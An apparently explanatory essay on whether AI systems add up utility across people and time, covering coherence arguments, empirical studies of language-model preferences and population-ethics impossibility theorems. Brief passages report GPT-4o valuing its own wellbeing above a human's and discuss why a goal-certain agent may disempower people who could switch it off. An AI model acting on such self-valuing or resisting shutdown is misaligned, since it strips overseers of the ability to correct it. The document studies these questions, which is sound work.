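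How AI systems are trained is only weak evidence about whether they add up utility over the whole future. Reinforcement learning usually adds up reward over an episode, a single attempt at a task such as one game or one programming problem. Nothing that happens after the episode affects the reward. Suppose an episode lasts ten periods, and an agent with a stock of 100 units earns √c in a period when it spends c. Spending 10 units per period earns 31.6 in total. An agent that spreads the stock over 100 periods spends 1 unit per period and earns only 10 within the episode, so training will push it towards spending faster.

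Training on short episodes discourages concern for the future when that concern reduces reward within the episode, but on a programming problem it may not. A system might write good code because it values good code, because it values reward, or because it expects good work to advance an aim far beyond the episode, and it would earn the same reward in all three cases. Short episodes therefore give no special reason to expect a long-horizon agent, but they don't rule one out. Training on an undiscounted total would not make the system care about that total either. The total determines how training changes the system, but the system need not contain any representation of it.

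### Would the threat of exploitation make AI a maximiser?

According to the coherence argument that Shah criticised, advanced AI will maximise expected utility because it will avoid sure losses. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, it pays for a banana, then a carrot, then an apple, and ends up where it began, three pennies poorer. The argument works only if violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions exposes an agent to this kind of loss.

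The philosopher Adam Bales thinks this argument fails at every step. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he points out that nobody has found a sure-loss argument for continuity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but refuse to accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be foolish, but the penny buys some safety, so the loss isn't certain. An AI that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave this way.

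Capable agents may also tolerate some exposure to sure losses. To impose such a loss, an opponent would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't protect the agent from fraud or threats, which are far more common ways of exploiting an agent. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as in the fruit example even if each member's preferences are consistent. Those companies still survive in competitive markets.

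Consistency also has drawbacks. An agent with a detailed picture of the world can't feasibly calculate expected utility exactly, and the effort that goes into consistency could go into better forecasts instead. Bales also describes an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its own successor. To make the successor consistent, the AI must reverse or drop one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes give something up to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would regard this as giving something up to make things worse.

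Finally, even if the argument succeeded, we could predict very little from it. The agent with the fruit maximises expected utility if it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Shah used his all-purpose utility function to raise the same problem, and Bales concludes that we would also need independent knowledge of what an AI values.

Bales accepts the weaker claim that development will push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations where someone is likely to exploit them. This is plausible, but it concerns only adding up utility across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, not across people or times.

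### What language models choose

Direct tests can show more about what systems value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, to find how often a model chose one outcome over the other. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that allows for inconsistent answers:

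**probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )**

The function Φ is 50% when the two means are equal and rises towards 100% as x's lead grows. A good fit means one ranking explains most of a model's choices, though it doesn't show that the model has feelings or desires.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, and the largest gave their highest-utility answer to open-ended questions more than 60% of the time. This evidence suggests that models become more like expected-utility maximisers as they get larger, at least when asked to choose.

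They don't resemble additive agents. To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's choices about different numbers of people:

**utility of N lives = a × ln N + b**

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000, whereas an additive agent that valued every life equally would count the second step as ten times as large. If the curve applied to gambles too, the model would be indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and an even chance of saving either 10,000 lives or one. An additive agent would value that gamble at about 5,000 lives. But additive and logarithmic agents make the same choice between two certain numbers of lives, so the shape of the curve depends partly on how inconsistently the model answers. Having the model choose between gambles on numbers of lives would better test whether it values them additively.

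The differences in how GPT-4o values lives across countries are harder to reconcile with an impartial sum. Mazeika and colleagues find that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a ratio that no realistic difference in how long or how well people live could justify. They also find that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

To measure how the models discount time, the researchers offered each one $1,000 now or some multiple of it after 1 to 60 months, and looked for the amount at which the model was indifferent. A hyperbolic curve, which gives money delayed by d a weight of 1/(1 + kd), fit GPT-4o's answers much better than a constant discount factor did. Larger models generally fit the hyperbolic curve better too. An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), used the same formula with delays of up to 50 years and found that all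 the models it tested favoured money now more strongly than people do.

Mazeika and colleagues infer that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, but their test covers too short a period to support that inference. The table compares a hyperbolic curve with a constant discount factor, using illustrative values that match at one year.

| Delay | Hyperbolic weight (k = 0.25 a year) | Weight with a constant β of 0.8 |
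|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 years | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 50 years | 0.07 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 years | 0.004 | about 10⁻⁹⁷ |

The curves are close together over the five years of the experiment and differ enormously only afterwards. Even the hyperbolic curve doesn't describe a long-horizon agent, because with these values a billion years at a constant level of welfare would count for less than 80 undiscounted years. Choices about money are also weak evidence of the pure discount rate, since someone who values all dates equally should still prefer $1,000 now if it can earn interest.

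*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) finds that language models answering questionnaires about utilitarian principles strongly endorse impartial beneficence (helping everyone equally) but strongly reject instrumental harm (hurting some people to help others). An agent that maximizes total utility would accept either one whenever it raised the total.

All these tests concern people who already exist. To test population ethics directly, researchers could ask a language model how many people should share the 1,000 units of the resource model. Its answers would distinguish between rules that agree about saving lives but differ about how many people should exist.

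### How stable are the preferences?

A utility function is useful for prediction only if it stays the same across situations. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether this holds for five models. They asked each model to choose among 50 outcomes, either with no task or during a task such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

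The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the relative sizes of the utilities changed much more. Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other for each pair of outcomes in every context, and for the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none of them when there was no task.

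The exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life compares numbers of people, while these ratios compare utilities, so the factor of 2.47 can't show how far that rate would move. A ratio of utilities also becomes erratic when the second utility is close to zero. But an agent that adds up utilities needs the exact gaps between them as well as their ranking, and it was the gaps that changed. Greater capability may not solve the problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent when the question wasn't part of a task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested.

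Some inconsistencies appear even when the context stays fixed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) includes a task in which seven open-weight models choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues also test for a weaker kind of inconsistency. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. They find more violations of this rule than random noise around a single ranking would produce.

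This doesn't entirely contradict *Utility Engineering*. That paper used a formula that lets some outcomes be noisier than others, which can violate the 70% rule. The formula can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, but such cycles were rare in the paper's largest models, and the later study gave smaller models harder choices.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws each answer from one of several consistent rankings, much as a committee's votes can form a cycle even when each member is consistent. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for human respondents and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B when it was asked which of two American cities has more people. That question has a right answer, so several rankings may reflect patchy knowledge as well as competing values.

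Stated preferences might also have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions, and promised that if a model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which promise each model had received.

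| Comparison | How often judges preferred the work produced under the first condition |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, compared with low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no different from chance. The models were capable of better work, because they did better when the prompt appealed for effort. They also did worse work when the cause was plainly harmful. An additive agent that believed the promise would have tried harder when more welfare depended on winning. The models may not have believed it, in which case their answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence about how they would treat people.

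### Four conditions that no ranking can meet

Whatever today's systems do, developers could try to build one that ranks futures by an explicit rule. In Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues that they shouldn't do so for high-stakes decisions about human lives. He starts from a theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius, which shows that every complete and consistent ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions. Two are the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. The other four are, roughly:

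- Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size that has more total and average welfare.
- Anti-Dominance: a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- Anti-Addition: adding a group of people can be bad even though adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- Extreme Priority: no number of excellent new lives can make up for lowering one person from barely above zero welfare to slightly below it.

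The proof arranges possible worlds in a circle, with each world better than the one before. Eckersley also uses a simpler theorem by Arrhenius, which has only four conditions. An example with four worlds shows how those conditions conflict.

| World | Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | 1,000 people at 101 and 20 million at 0.01 | 301,000 | 0.015 |
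| Crowded | 20,001,000 people at 0.02 | 400,020 | 0.02 |
| Improved | 20,001,000 people at 0.03 | 600,030 | 0.03 |

Each condition settles one comparison:

- Dominance Addition: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a world worse. Mixed is therefore at least as good as Small.
- Inequality Aversion: if the worse-off group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have a welfare slightly above that group's level. Crowded is therefore at least as good as Mixed.
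- Egalitarian Dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off. Improved is therefore better than Crowded.
- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. If Small is such a population, it is at least as good as Improved.

Together, these comparisons imply that Improved is better than itself, which is impossible. The particular numbers don't matter, because whatever population satisfies Quality, Inequality Aversion guarantees that some number of badly off people is large enough for the argument to work. The total view avoids the contradiction by rejecting Quality, and the average view avoids it by rejecting Dominance Addition.

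### Leaving comparisons open

Eckersley proposes that an AI system should sometimes have no answer to which of two worlds is better. This is different from treating them as equally good, because the system may still have no answer after one world is slightly improved.

Leaving one comparison open isn't enough. Suppose the system keeps the first three conditions but doesn't rank Small against Improved. It still ranks Improved above Crowded, Crowded at least as high as Mixed, and Mixed at least as high as Small. By transitivity, Improved is better than Small, so the comparison isn't open.

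The same proof works for a circle of any length. If the system keeps every comparison except the one between the last world and the first, the others link those two worlds in a chain and settle their order. The system must therefore leave at least two comparisons open. Two are enough in this example, because a system that doesn't rank Small against any other world can rank the remaining three without contradiction.

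Eckersley also considers giving a probability to each comparison, as if there were a correct ranking that nobody knows for certain. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n conditions, this minimum is 1/n. A designer who is certain of Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance must give a probability of violation of at least 50% to Quality or to Dominance Addition.

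### What would an uncertain agent do?

A system that leaves some comparisons between outcomes undecided still has to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask people, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal or do research to settle the question. He admits none of these is ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences, which may violate the condition the system was unsure about.

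A system that treats open comparisons as permission to choose either option can end up with one it ranks below the option it started with. If it has not ranked Small against Improved or Mixed, it may exchange Improved for Small and later Small for Mixed, which it ranks as definitely worse than Improved. It can avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than any of them, but a system that loses the record, or passes its work to another system, loses that protection.

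Probabilities allow more precise rules. Under one of Eckersley's rules, the system takes the action most likely to be best if its lead over the next action is large enough, and otherwise asks for supervision. This rule ignores how much is at stake under each theory, but multiplying the stakes by the probabilities can be worse. Suppose a system gives the average view a probability of 99% and the total view 1%, and adds up their scores with those weights. Small scores 1,099 and Improved scores about 6,000, so the system chooses Improved, following the total view even though it considers that view almost certainly false. Eckersley makes a similar objection to fixed exchange rates between total and average welfare. A rate that seems sensible for today's population would give the average almost no influence once technology allowed a much larger population.

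Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty will make powerful AI less dangerous. An agent certain of its goal has reason to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one may be more likely to let others make their own choices. He offers this as a conjecture and allows an exception for people who threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception is large because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly any objective it might have.

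Uncertainty about which rule is right restrains an agent only where the rules conflict. In the resource model with 600 people, fewer births score better under the total view, the average view and a critical level of 1, so an agent unsure which of the three was right would still be sure about limiting births. With 200 people the three rules conflict, and the agent would have reason to hesitate.

### Learning values from people

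Developers could let a system learn values from human choices instead of choosing a rule. In one method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine uses people's behaviour to work out what they want. Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed it in 2016. Eckersley replies that if the learned values form a complete ranking, the theorem applies to them as it does to a formula. People's own choices may also be inconsistent, since each of the four conditions seems right to many people.

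The usual way to learn from comparisons can hide such a conflict. The Bradley–Terry model, which Chawla and colleagues describe as the basis of reward models for training language models, gives each option a score s and predicts

**probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sₓ − sᵧ)))**

Suppose supervisors compare each neighbouring pair in the circle equally often and follow the relevant condition 90% of the time. Every world then wins 90% of its comparisons with one neighbour and 10% with the other. The best-fitting scores are all equal, even though the supervisors had a clear preference in every pair, so the system learns to be indifferent between 1,000 people with excellent lives and 20 million whose lives are barely worth living. A system that learned several rankings could preserve the conflict, but it would still need a rule for acting on those rankings.

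Learning also gives the decision to people who exist now. Eckersley notes that pooling their preferences may favour person-affecting views without anyone having chosen those views. In a related approach, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small language model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the simulated citizens came from profiles in the United States census, so future people were represented only by citizens who cared about them.

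A system that asks a language model what people want, instead of asking the people, faces another difficulty. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of what a person would pay for different items. The difference between two estimates should match the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. They found that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. Hibbard's agent, which relies on a model of each person to rate possible futures, would need far more consistent estimates than these.

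### The case for writing down a rule

Refusing to adopt a rule doesn't remove the trade-offs. Suppose a health service can spend £1 million either on fertility treatment that leads to 40 births or on operations that give existing patients 1,000 more healthy years. If each child would live 80 healthy years, the treatment adds 3,200 healthy years. If the service chooses the operations because it thinks they do more good, it is giving a year of a new life less than about 31% of the weight of a year for an existing patient, even if nobody has written that figure down. Writing it down lets patients and voters dispute it and auditors check whether the service applies it consistently.

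A defender of explicit rules can also accept one of Arrhenius's unwelcome conclusions. The 29 philosophers and economists held that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be satisfactory. On their view, a designer could drop Quality, which breaks the circle. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into powerful systems while people disagree so much about it. His objection is strongest for a decision that would fix the size of the population for centuries, and weaker for the health service, which can correct its figure next year.

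His own proposal can be just as open to inspection if developers publish which comparisons the system leaves undecided and how it handles them. But a human supervisor still has to decide each case the system refers. If the supervisor always pays for the operations, the health service has in effect adopted a weight below 31%, and others could infer this from a published record of the decisions.
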